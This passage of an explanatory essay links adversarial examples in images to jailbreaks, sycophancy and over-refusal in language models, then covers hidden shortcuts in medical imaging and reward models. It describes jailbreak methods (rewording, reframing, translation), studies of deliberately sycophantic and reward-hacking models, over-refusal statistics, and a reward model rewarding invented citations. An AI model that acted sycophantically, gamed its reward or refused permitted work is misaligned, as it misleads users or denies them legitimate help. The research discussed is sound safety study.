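| The dog, altered to make A answer "cat" | −0.5, cat | −2, cat | −0.5, cat |
| The dog, altered to split A and B | 1, dog | −2, cat | 4, dog |
| A cat, altered to split A and B | −1, cat | −4, cat | 2, dog |

In the second row, the most efficient attack on A lowers S and a by 1.5 each, so people's answer changes too. This resembles what Gaziv and colleagues found. An ordinary network might use S + 10a instead. The most efficient attack would reach the same score of −2 by lowering a by about 0.3 and S by about 0.03, and people would still see a dog.

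In the last two rows, the search lowers a and raises b by 3 each. It leaves S unchanged because S affects both models the same way, so changing it would not make them disagree. People agree with B on one picture and with A on the other, so each model matches them half the time. A third robust model that uses S plus a pattern of its own would usually agree with people, but would sometimes go wrong when that pattern was strong. The 17 other models behaved roughly this way.

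The example assumes that robust models share more with people than ordinary models do. Golan and colleagues' results support this for small images, but Reznik and colleagues tested only robust models, so their experiment does not show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. Their pictures and human answers are public, so anyone could run ordinary networks on them. A fair comparison would also need pictures designed to make ordinary networks disagree, because the existing ones target weaknesses of robust classifiers that ordinary networks may not share.

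## Jailbreaks as unequal treatment of equivalent requests

Language models make the same two errors as image classifiers, oversensitivity and excessive invariance. Two requests are equivalent if a competent person would give them the same answer. A model that refuses a harmful request but complies with an equivalent one is oversensitive. Jailbreaks exploit this by rewording a request, framing it differently or translating it into another language. The most common form of excessive invariance is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

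### A question with and without an opinion

Suppose a user asks, "Which planet is closest to the Sun, (A) Venus or (B) Mercury?" Another asks the same question but adds, "I think it's A." The opinion doesn't change which planet is closest, so the answer should be B both times. A model that switches to A is sycophantic, meaning it adopts the user's beliefs even when they are wrong.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that standard training tends to miss such failures because it scores each answer separately. They propose scoring related inputs together:

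φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

R is the relation between the inputs x₁ and x₂, and S is the relation that should then hold between the outputs y₁ and y₂. The bracket is 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it fails, so φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one. In the planet example, R is "the same question apart from the user's opinion" and S is "the same answer". Answering B and then A scores −1, while answering B both times scores 0.

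Answering A both times or refusing both questions also scores 0. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistent by being overly cautious, and suggest combining consistency with training that rewards helpful, specific answers. S can also require answers to differ, for example between harmful and harmless requests, so the framework can express both errors.

### Training a model to match its own plain answers

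Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models on pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the request, and the wrapped prompt adds a user's opinion or a jailbreak. Their main method trains on outputs:

1. Record the current model's response to the clean prompt.
2. Train the model to give that response to the wrapped prompt.

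For sycophancy, the clean prompts were multiple-choice questions and the added opinion always favoured a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only pairs where the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

The other method trains on the model's internal activations. It minimises

E over t, l of ‖h_θ(wrapped) − h_init(clean)‖²

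Here h is the activation at layer l and token position t (a token is roughly a word or part of one). The target h_init comes from the original model, and training adjusts the parameters θ. The average covers only the closing text that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. In effect, the training is meant to make the wrapped prompt a metamer of the clean one.

Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations could help. They copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent.

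The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. The researchers trained separate copies for sycophancy (the first two columns of figures) and jailbreaks (the other three). The last row is a comparison that used target responses from older models.

| Training | Avoids user's wrong answer | General knowledge | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
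|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Activations | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Outputs | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older models' responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The gain on sycophancy was small, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash already resisted most wrong opinions. Output training improved Gemma 3 4B, a weaker model, from 62.1 to 74.0 percent.

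Output training stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, which are written to look harmful. The drop on XSTest, another set of such requests, is less certain because it is about ten of 86 prompts. Irpan and colleagues write that activation training had virtually no effect on harmless requests. That fits their Gemma results better than their Gemini 2.5 Flash results, where the average of the last two columns fell from 93.8 to 88.3 percent, though that drop could also be due to chance.

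The researchers' choice of jailbreak pairs may explain the over-refusal. Every target response was a refusal, so the model could learn either to ignore the jailbreak wrapping or to refuse any wrapped request. Only the first is an invariance people would want. Adding harmless requests in the same wrapping, with helpful answers as targets, would teach the model the difference. The researchers expect that mixing in harmless examples would reduce over-refusal, but they left them out to compare the methods in isolation.

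It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from consistency. Training on refusals written by the previous Gemini model cut the jailbreak success rate to 11.2 percent, with less over-refusal than output training. The case for using a model's own responses is stronger for sycophancy, where training on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo badly damaged the model's general knowledge.

The two methods seem to change models in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B learned to give matching outputs, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to treat two prompts alike without representing them more alike, so robust behaviour may not always come from better-aligned representations.

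### Learning from the model's own mistakes

With output training, the target responses are fixed in advance, so the model never practises on what it would actually say to a wrapped prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model respond to the wrapped prompt and then score each word (again, strictly each token) with a frozen copy of the original model that sees only the clean prompt:

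δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier words, wrapped) − log π_T(y_t | earlier words, clean)

Here π_θ and π_T are the probabilities that the model in training and the frozen copy, respectively, give to the word y_t. Suppose the model gives "Venus" a probability of 0.6 and "Mercury" 0.4 when the prompt includes the user's opinion. Without the opinion, the frozen copy gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Then δ is log(0.6/0.05) = 2.48 for "Venus" and log(0.4/0.95) = −0.86 for "Mercury". Training lowers the average of δ over the model's own responses, which is 1.14 here, by making "Venus" less likely. The average reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

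On three open models, the average share of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4 percent to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for output training.

The difference was larger for jailbreaks when the attacker could adapt to the defended model. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods kept the success rate below 5 percent. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 16.9 and 12.0 percent of harmful requests for two Qwen models with output training, but on only 0 and 1.2 percent with the new method. As with image defences, fixed attacks made the weaker defence look better than it was. The test used 83 requests and included only attacks that reframe a request, so it provides little evidence about translation or other kinds of rewording.

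After training with the new method, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1 to 37.9 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8 to 59.2 percent on a mathematics test, so "minimal capability degradation" is too generous a description of the jailbreak results. Output training did even more damage, reducing the mathematics score of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from 90.6 to 6.8 percent. But Han and colleagues ran output training for five to nine passes over 100 harmful requests, while Irpan and colleagues used a single pass over a larger set, so the comparison may make output training look worse than it is.

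### Consistent but wrong

Adversarial training for images uses labels from people. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt, without checking whether that answer is right.

Some of the sycophancy results show this directly. Han and colleagues report how often each model chose the user's wrong answer and how much of that was due to the opinion. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without seeing the opinion.

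| Model | With opinion, before training | With opinion, after | Without opinion, before | Without opinion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

Training removed most of the opinion's influence but left the models' ordinary mistakes almost unchanged.

The outcome can be worse if the model's plain answers are already bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven consistency methods on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too.

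Only 25 percent of the 174 consistency-training runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. On average, activation training raised the sycophancy rate by 18.8 percentage points and output training raised it by 10.0, although the second increase was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani explain that Irpan and colleagues started with models whose clean answers were mostly sound, while their own models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. Consistency training then spread that behaviour to more prompts.

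The same two methods reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by 55.2 points (activation training) and 48.5 points (output training). Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviors that are stable across prompts, such as agreeing and giving praise, and weakens ones that vary. In support, they found that the responses of a small and a large model to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of one model's responses to different wordings.

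The danger is probably smaller for models that have already had standard training on human feedback. Across the Llama models tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in versions without that training and barely changed in versions with it. But consistency training made the deliberately misbehaving models more likely to help with harmful requests. Their average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training of any kind might have had a similar effect, but the result is a good reason to test refusals again after consistency training.

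### How often models refuse harmless requests

A fair test of over-refusal compares harmless requests with harmful ones that are otherwise similar. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests for *RefusalBench*. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly controlled microbe or a toxin. They call the last group "dual-use" because the work could help either research or an attack.

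They tested 19 models in May 2026 and calculated J, the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A model that refused every dual-use request and no harmless ones would have a J of 1. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
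| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything and Llama 3.3 almost nothing, so both treated harmless and dual-use requests nearly alike, which makes them excessively invariant on this test. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused far more of the harmless ones.

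J counts refusing the dual-use requests as correct, which is debatable because they were presented as legitimate research. The figures also describe the services people use, which may include filters separate from the models. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of the Claude models' refusals fell under a single category, safety policy, which suggests standard filter responses more than case-by-case judgment.

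Refusing more harmless requests does not necessarily make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them older, and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Some models had low rates of both errors and others had high rates of both, so a model need not trade one for the other. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80 percent of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16 percent of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata, an Indian model, were 40.70 and 11.70 percent. A sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

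Particular words or topics seem to trigger many of the mistaken refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. It had apparently linked mentions of a group with hate speech, much as an image classifier might link a green background with frogs.

In the newest models, over-refusal depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 very rarely over-refuses on everyday topics such as user wellbeing. But at the model's release in June 2026, Anthropic automatically rerouted certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company was being deliberately cautious and expected to reroute some legitimate work.

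According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions and about 35 percent of tasks in another test. Anthropic's early figure, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. Both can be true if most people rarely ask about the restricted subjects, so an average over all users can hide a very high rate for biologists.

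Later releases have kept some of these limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes safeguards that still block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A model can also improve on one error while getting worse on the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, in contrast, had high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

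### Where the comparison with images strains

Text has no agreed distance measure that could serve as a perturbation budget. "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is closest to the Earth?" differ by one word but have different answers, while a translation can change every word and keep the answer. Pixel distances can also fail to match changes in meaning, but an image budget at least defines a fixed set of changes to test. Without such a set for text, a jailbreak success rate covers only the attacks somebody tried. There is also no obvious text equivalent of measuring how much of image space a model assigns to "cat".

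Pres and colleagues suggest letting a task-specific checker or another language model judge whether two prompts are equivalent. This is practical, but it leaves part of the problem to the judge, just as image methods leave part of it to a learned visual distance. If the judge misses a relevant difference, training will teach the model to ignore that difference.

Context can also rightly change the answer. A nurse asking about a drug dose may need a different answer from a worried parent, whereas a user's opinion about the planets is irrelevant to a factual question about them. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training could make models too rigid where sensitivity to context is useful. They also discuss cases where answers should vary with a user's values, which raises disputes about whose judgment should set the standard.

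Even in the planet example, identical responses may not be ideal. A good teacher would say "Mercury" to both users but might also explain to the second why Venus is a common wrong guess. Output training pushes the model to respond as if the user had said nothing. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. Their tests would not have caught this problem, because they checked multiple-choice answers and whether the model refused, not how well it responded to what a user had said.

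Stated purpose is the hardest case. *RefusalBench* includes a separate set of requests that every model should refuse, and one requirement for inclusion is that a request has no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. The benchmark therefore treats purpose as relevant, while jailbreak training teaches models to disregard a purpose that merely disguises a harmful request. Both are reasonable, but the same words can be an honest explanation from one user and a cover story from another. People can label a photograph of a cat from the picture alone, but the fact that matters most in judging a request may be missing from its text.

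The definition of equivalence also does not cover attacks that hide a harmful purpose so well that a competent person would help too. The model's answer then matches the human one, so it is not an invariance failure. The harm could be just as great, but closer agreement with people would not prevent it. Preventing it would take other measures, such as checking who the user is or limiting what the model will provide to anyone.

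## Whether human perception remains the right target

Human judgment can fall short as a standard for images as well as for requests. The experiments with relabelled photographs showed that some patterns people cannot see predict the label, so a model that ignored everything people miss would lose that information. Whether it should ignore those patterns depends on what makes an answer correct.

### Who or what decides the right answer

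People's judgment comes close to defining the right answer to "Does this picture show a cat?", but the answer to "Does this patient have pneumonia?" depends on the patient's lungs, and every doctor who looks at the X-ray could be wrong. For this reason, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake, not just a departure from human judgment. They give the example of a model that classifies numbers as prime or not prime, which should classify 91 (7 times 13) as not prime even if most people in a hurry would call it prime.

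Many tasks have a correct answer that doesn't depend on human perception but still rely on human judgment for their labels. Medical datasets, for example, often label images by what doctors reported instead of by whether the patient had the disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* used labels that a program had extracted from written X-ray reports. If a radiologist missed a case of pneumonia, the label is wrong too, and a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

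Adding a faint pattern to an X-ray file doesn't give the patient pneumonia, so a model is wrong to change its answer, just as it is with an altered picture of a dog. The two tasks differ when the images are unaltered. People decide what counts as a picture of a dog, so what they can see is enough to label it correctly. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on human judgment, and the X-ray may contain useful evidence that people can't see. A model that ignores that evidence can be less accurate.

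### Sex and heart risk in photographs of the eye

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. For yes-or-no traits they report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the trait higher than a random person without it, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing.

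The AUC for sex was 0.97 in both groups. In UK Biobank, the model's age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age. For heart attacks and similar events over the next five years, the AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a standard European risk calculator, though this comparison is based on only 150 events. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so much of the model's success in predicting these events may come from estimating age, which the doctor already knows.

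Maps of the image regions a network used pointed mainly to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but they didn't show which property of the disc matters. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used such maps only as a source of ideas. They trained their own network to predict sex and used visualisations of its decisions to list 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those also held up on another 400. In those five, men's eyes had longer blood vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

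They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had done no better than chance at telling the sexes apart. After a brief training session, the doctors did much better. The pattern was visible to humans, but nobody had learned to look for it.

The five differences probably don't explain everything the networks detect. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which measurements of colour, disc shape and vessel position gave an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults, well below 0.97. Some of the rest may be specific to particular clinics or cameras. In Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, accuracy fell from 86.5 percent to 78.6 percent on photographs from an outside source.

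### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that scans don't show a patient's race. The networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, even when the training and test images came from different hospital systems. Their AUC on mammograms was 0.81.

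Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how the networks recognised a patient's race from X-rays, but found no specific feature responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Removing the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it. Networks trained on only the fine detail still succeeded when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

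Later work suggests that the prediction depends on how hospitals take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect the prediction, and that correcting for them reduces a racial bias in diagnosis. *RadDiff* (2026) examined X-rays that a network confidently classified as from White or Asian patients, and attributed the network's success largely to non-biological cues. Gichoya and colleagues had found that prediction still worked within one hospital and on one type of machine, but staff can use the same machine differently for different patients, for example by taking a different view.

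According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models that predicted age and sex from heart ultrasounds kept working at other hospitals, while race prediction was less accurate and did not carry over well. Men's and women's hearts differ in known ways, but standard heart measurements hardly vary by race. At least part of the race signal therefore seems to reflect the circumstances of a patient's care rather than anatomy.

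A diagnostic model can also contain information about race without using it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal representation. On X-rays from an outside hospital, cropping each image to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 to 0.738). Cropping changed neither AUC on images from the original hospital.

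Sutariya and Petersen cite evidence that diagnostic networks encode race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests they learn little or no racial shortcut. This evidence doesn't measure whether the networks use the racial information they encode. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, however, describes research which found that models do seem to use demographic traits as shortcuts when they diagnose.

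### Valuable and harmful signals

The main worry about hidden racial cues is underdiagnosis, where a model wrongly declares a patient healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that such a patient gets no treatment when they need it. If a model learns that X-rays taken in a certain way usually come from healthier people, it may overlook disease in anyone whose X-ray was taken that way. Radiologists cannot see race in X-rays, which looks like a safeguard here, and a model that shared this inability would be safer.

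But overlooking evidence in an X-ray can hurt patients. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* describes a network that learned to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported. This offered a way to reduce previously unexplained racial disparities in pain. Limiting the network to what radiologists already look for could have kept that evidence hidden.

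The same signal can both help and harm patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* used a sex-predicting network to look for differences in how diabetes damages men's and women's eyes. Finding such differences might improve treatment. The same ability could let an insurer infer things from an eye photograph that a patient never agreed to disclose.

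Whether people can see a pattern is a poor guide to whether a model should rely on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts in X-rays. Anyone can see a drain, but doctors insert one to treat a problem they have already found, so a model that relies on drains is good at finding patients who are already being treated and need the model least.

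### Signal, noise and artifact

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that researchers wrongly treat every pattern as either signal or noise. Some are what Buckner calls artifacts, patterns that come partly from the method of recording or processing. They can be useful for prediction without being features of the thing under study. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, reveals where the light source is, but its shape and colour depend on the lens as well as the light.

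A mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Suppose someone approximates a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 by adding up smooth waves. Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is therefore very useful for locating the jump but misleading about the signal's height.

The relabelling experiments show that random noise can't fully explain the patterns that networks use, but those patterns could still be artifacts, which remain predictive as long as the process that creates them stays the same.

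Buckner is equally worried about throwing away real features. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people. Those contrasts may be essential to understanding why a mating display works. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that people can trust their sense of which things are alike because evolution shaped it to track properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner replies that this gives little reason to expect that sense to work for protein folding or quantum physics, which our ancestors never had to deal with.

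Buckner proposes three ways to decide which patterns to trust:

- **Trace their causes.** Researchers should catalogue the patterns that networks find and work out which design choices produce them. Image generators used to produce faint checkerboards, for example, until researchers traced these to one step in the networks and changed it.
- **Triangulate.** A pattern that turns up under many different methods is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.
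- **Intervene.** If changing the pattern changes other things in the way a theory predicts, it is probably more than an artifact.

Triangulation works only if the methods differ in the right ways, and nobody knows which ways those are until the causes are clear. Networks trained on X-rays from the same hospital could all rely on the same quirk of its scanner. Training can also make a method ignore a real feature, as contrastive learning may do with faint patterns.

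A deeper problem is that intervention can't distinguish a pattern in the thing observed from one that arises in the observer. Buckner once had a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a certain forest in bright sun, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly. He argues that the migraine was still not a feature of the forest because treating it would not change the trees. But covering a measles rash doesn't cure measles either, and doctors are right to rely on rashes. Reversing the test doesn't help, since curing the measles removes the rash and felling the trees would prevent the migraine. To learn that the rash arises in the patient and the migraine in the observer, we need to know the whole process. Buckner allows that requiring a successful intervention may be too strict for some sciences.

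The choice of what to intervene on also matters. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested the suspicion that a model was judging skin lesions partly by the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark them for biopsy. Adding ink marks to pictures of plain skin confirmed it. The experiment shows what the model relies on, but it takes medical knowledge to know that ink doesn't cause cancer.

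Knowing where a pattern comes from is the best way to tell when it will fail, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. A pragmatist's objection that a pattern's origin doesn't matter if it keeps predicting is therefore fair only while conditions stay the same. A better objection is that "artifact" has no fixed meaning. Buckner accepts that it depends on the purpose, so no purely technical test could permanently settle which patterns are artifacts. J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so there they are part of the picture. Traces of how a hospital took an X-ray are artifacts to someone diagnosing pneumonia, but they are the main evidence for someone checking whether the hospital treats patients equally.

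### What an invisible pattern is worth under attack

A model that relies on a genuine sign of disease can be fooled if somebody can fake that sign. Suppose that a disease leaves a very faint trace in an X-ray, and that an attacker can add the same trace to a healthy patient's image. The two files could be identical, so no model that sees only the image can get both right. A model trained to ignore changes that small will miss the disease in some patients who have it. This is excessive invariance again, except that the correct label depends on whether the patient has the disease, not on what a human viewer perceives.

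How much to rely on the trace then depends on how common attacks are. In an invented example, one model uses only visible features and is right 80 percent of the time, attacked or not. Another also uses an invisible pattern. It is right 90 percent of the time on untouched images but only 10 percent of the time under attack. If a share *a* of all images is attacked, its overall accuracy is

0.9(1 − a) + 0.1a = 0.9 − 0.8a

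The model with the invisible pattern is more than 80 percent accurate, and so the better model, only if fewer than 12.5 percent of images are attacked. Its accuracy is 86 percent when 5 percent of images are attacked and 74 percent when 20 percent are.

The threshold drops quickly if attackers choose images where mistakes are expensive. If an error on an attacked image costs *c* times as much as any other error, the invisible pattern is worth using only when

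a < 1/(1 + 7c)

With *c* = 5, that is about 2.8 percent. The share of attacks isn't fixed either, since relying on a pattern that is easy to fake gives people a reason to fake it. But a hospital that controls its images from scanner to screen may face almost no attacks. Accidental changes can still do similar damage, as Mouton and colleagues found with tissue slides.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

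Even when people set the label, human perception is a less definite standard than it sounds. Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that imitates how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. They changed each colour value by up to 32 on a 0 to 255 scale. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

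People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so a general loss of image quality doesn't explain the effect. In another test, the picture showed neither category, for example an aeroplane when the choices were cat and dog, and people picked the category the attacker intended more than half the time. With no time limit, they were generally not fooled.

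In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found a weaker effect even without a time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph and were asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When no colour value had changed by more than 2, they chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like 52 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3 percent of the time. Asking about a different category changed people's choices between the same two pictures, so they weren't just picking the more distorted one.

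Nobody thought the omelette was a cat, and people made relatively few errors when naming single pictures, even with changes of 16. The forced-choice result still shows that there is no sharp line between what people see and what they ignore, because a change can influence the choice without affecting what anyone would call the picture.

People also differ in how they see the same image. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement with networks on adversarial images varied widely between participants. Buckner mentions the viral 2015 photograph of a dress, which some people saw as blue and others as gold, depending on the lighting they unconsciously assumed. In that case, someone can check the color by looking at the dress itself, but most adversarial images depict no real scene, so there may be nothing to check.

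### Other possible targets

"Match human perception" could therefore give way to several other standards:

| Target | Where it works well | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What most people see at a glance | Cheap labels for everyday objects | Small changes can mislead people in a hurry |
| What people judge with time, training and tools | Objects and subtle visible signs | There is no obvious point at which to stop training them |
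| What is true of the world, such as a confirmed disease | Diagnosis and scientific prediction | It rewards artifacts for as long as they predict |
| Only patterns whose origin researchers understand | Uses where conditions may change | Real signals may go unused for years |
| Similar results for different groups of patients | Detecting harm from hidden cues | A model can be equally bad for everyone |

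Elsayed and colleagues test people who have only a moment to judge, and treat the judgment of people with unlimited time as the truth. They acknowledge that fooling unhurried people would require a better source of truth than human labels. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove racial information from scans, so they favour checking models for racial bias and designing them to equalise outcomes. Sutariya and Petersen's finding that cropping reduced this information only slightly supports that doubt.

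For naming objects, the judgment people reach when given enough time still seems the best target. For diagnosis, the patient's actual condition should come first. But a model trained only on outcomes will use any artifact that helps, so it also needs tests on images from other hospitals, separate results for each group of patients, and some protection against tampering. Human perception can still be a useful check on diagnosis. Delavari and colleagues translated a network's hidden cues into vessel lengths and branch counts, which other researchers could then measure and doctors could look for in a particular eye.

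## Defining values by reference to human judgment

If people's considered judgment largely settles what a picture shows, perhaps it also settles what is good, or at least what an AI system should treat as good. Developers already train language models roughly this way. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a network to predict the choices, and use its predictions to train the language model. As with image labels, human responses define the target, and a network learns it from a limited sample. A search can then find inputs on which the network and people disagree.

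### Optimising against a learned judge

The network that predicts people's choices is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to the choices with a formula such as

p(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores mean a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of two points means about 88 percent.

Suppose that people care only about accuracy, which they rate from 0 to 10. In the training sample, accurate answers also tend to cite more sources, so the reward model learns to add the number of sources to the accuracy rating.

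| Answer | Accuracy | Sources cited | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 2 | 11, mostly invented | 13 |
| C | 2 | 30, mostly invented | 32 |

The reward model makes both of the errors that image classifiers make. It gives two answers the same score although people see a relevant difference between them (excessive invariance), and it scores one answer far above another although people see no improvement (oversensitivity). A language model trained to raise the score will learn to write answers that are overrated in this second way. This happens without an attacker, because training itself searches for high-scoring answers.

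Developers usually restrict this search by penalising the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty works a little like a perturbation budget and involves a similar trade-off. A strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, while a weak one lets it reach answers like C. Developers can also ask people to judge the new answers and retrain the reward model on those judgments, much as adversarial training trains a classifier on altered images.

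The attack on DreamSim, the image metric tuned on human similarity judgments, shows how badly a learned judge can fail when a search targets its errors. But the attack used gradients to adjust every pixel, and a language model has less direct control over its score.

### Colours and values

Philosophers have a name for concepts that human responses define. As Pettit (2005) recounts in *Response-Dependence Theories*, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts such as red. Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, describes the kind of property involved:

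F = the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C

For red, R is the experience of something looking red, S is standard perceivers and C is standard viewing conditions.

Normal people in good light also judge square things to be square, but this doesn't make "square" response-dependent. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, explains the difference with the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. People's judgments of squareness detect a shape that things have anyway, whereas on the response-dependent view of colour, people's responses determine which things are red.

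In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis applies the same idea to values. Roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to Nolan's *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking in this sense. The ideal condition is imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means vividly imagining what the thing would be like.

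Michael Smith (1989) specifies the conditions differently. For Smith, an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, doing it is desirable, other things being equal.

| Target | Response | Whose response | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
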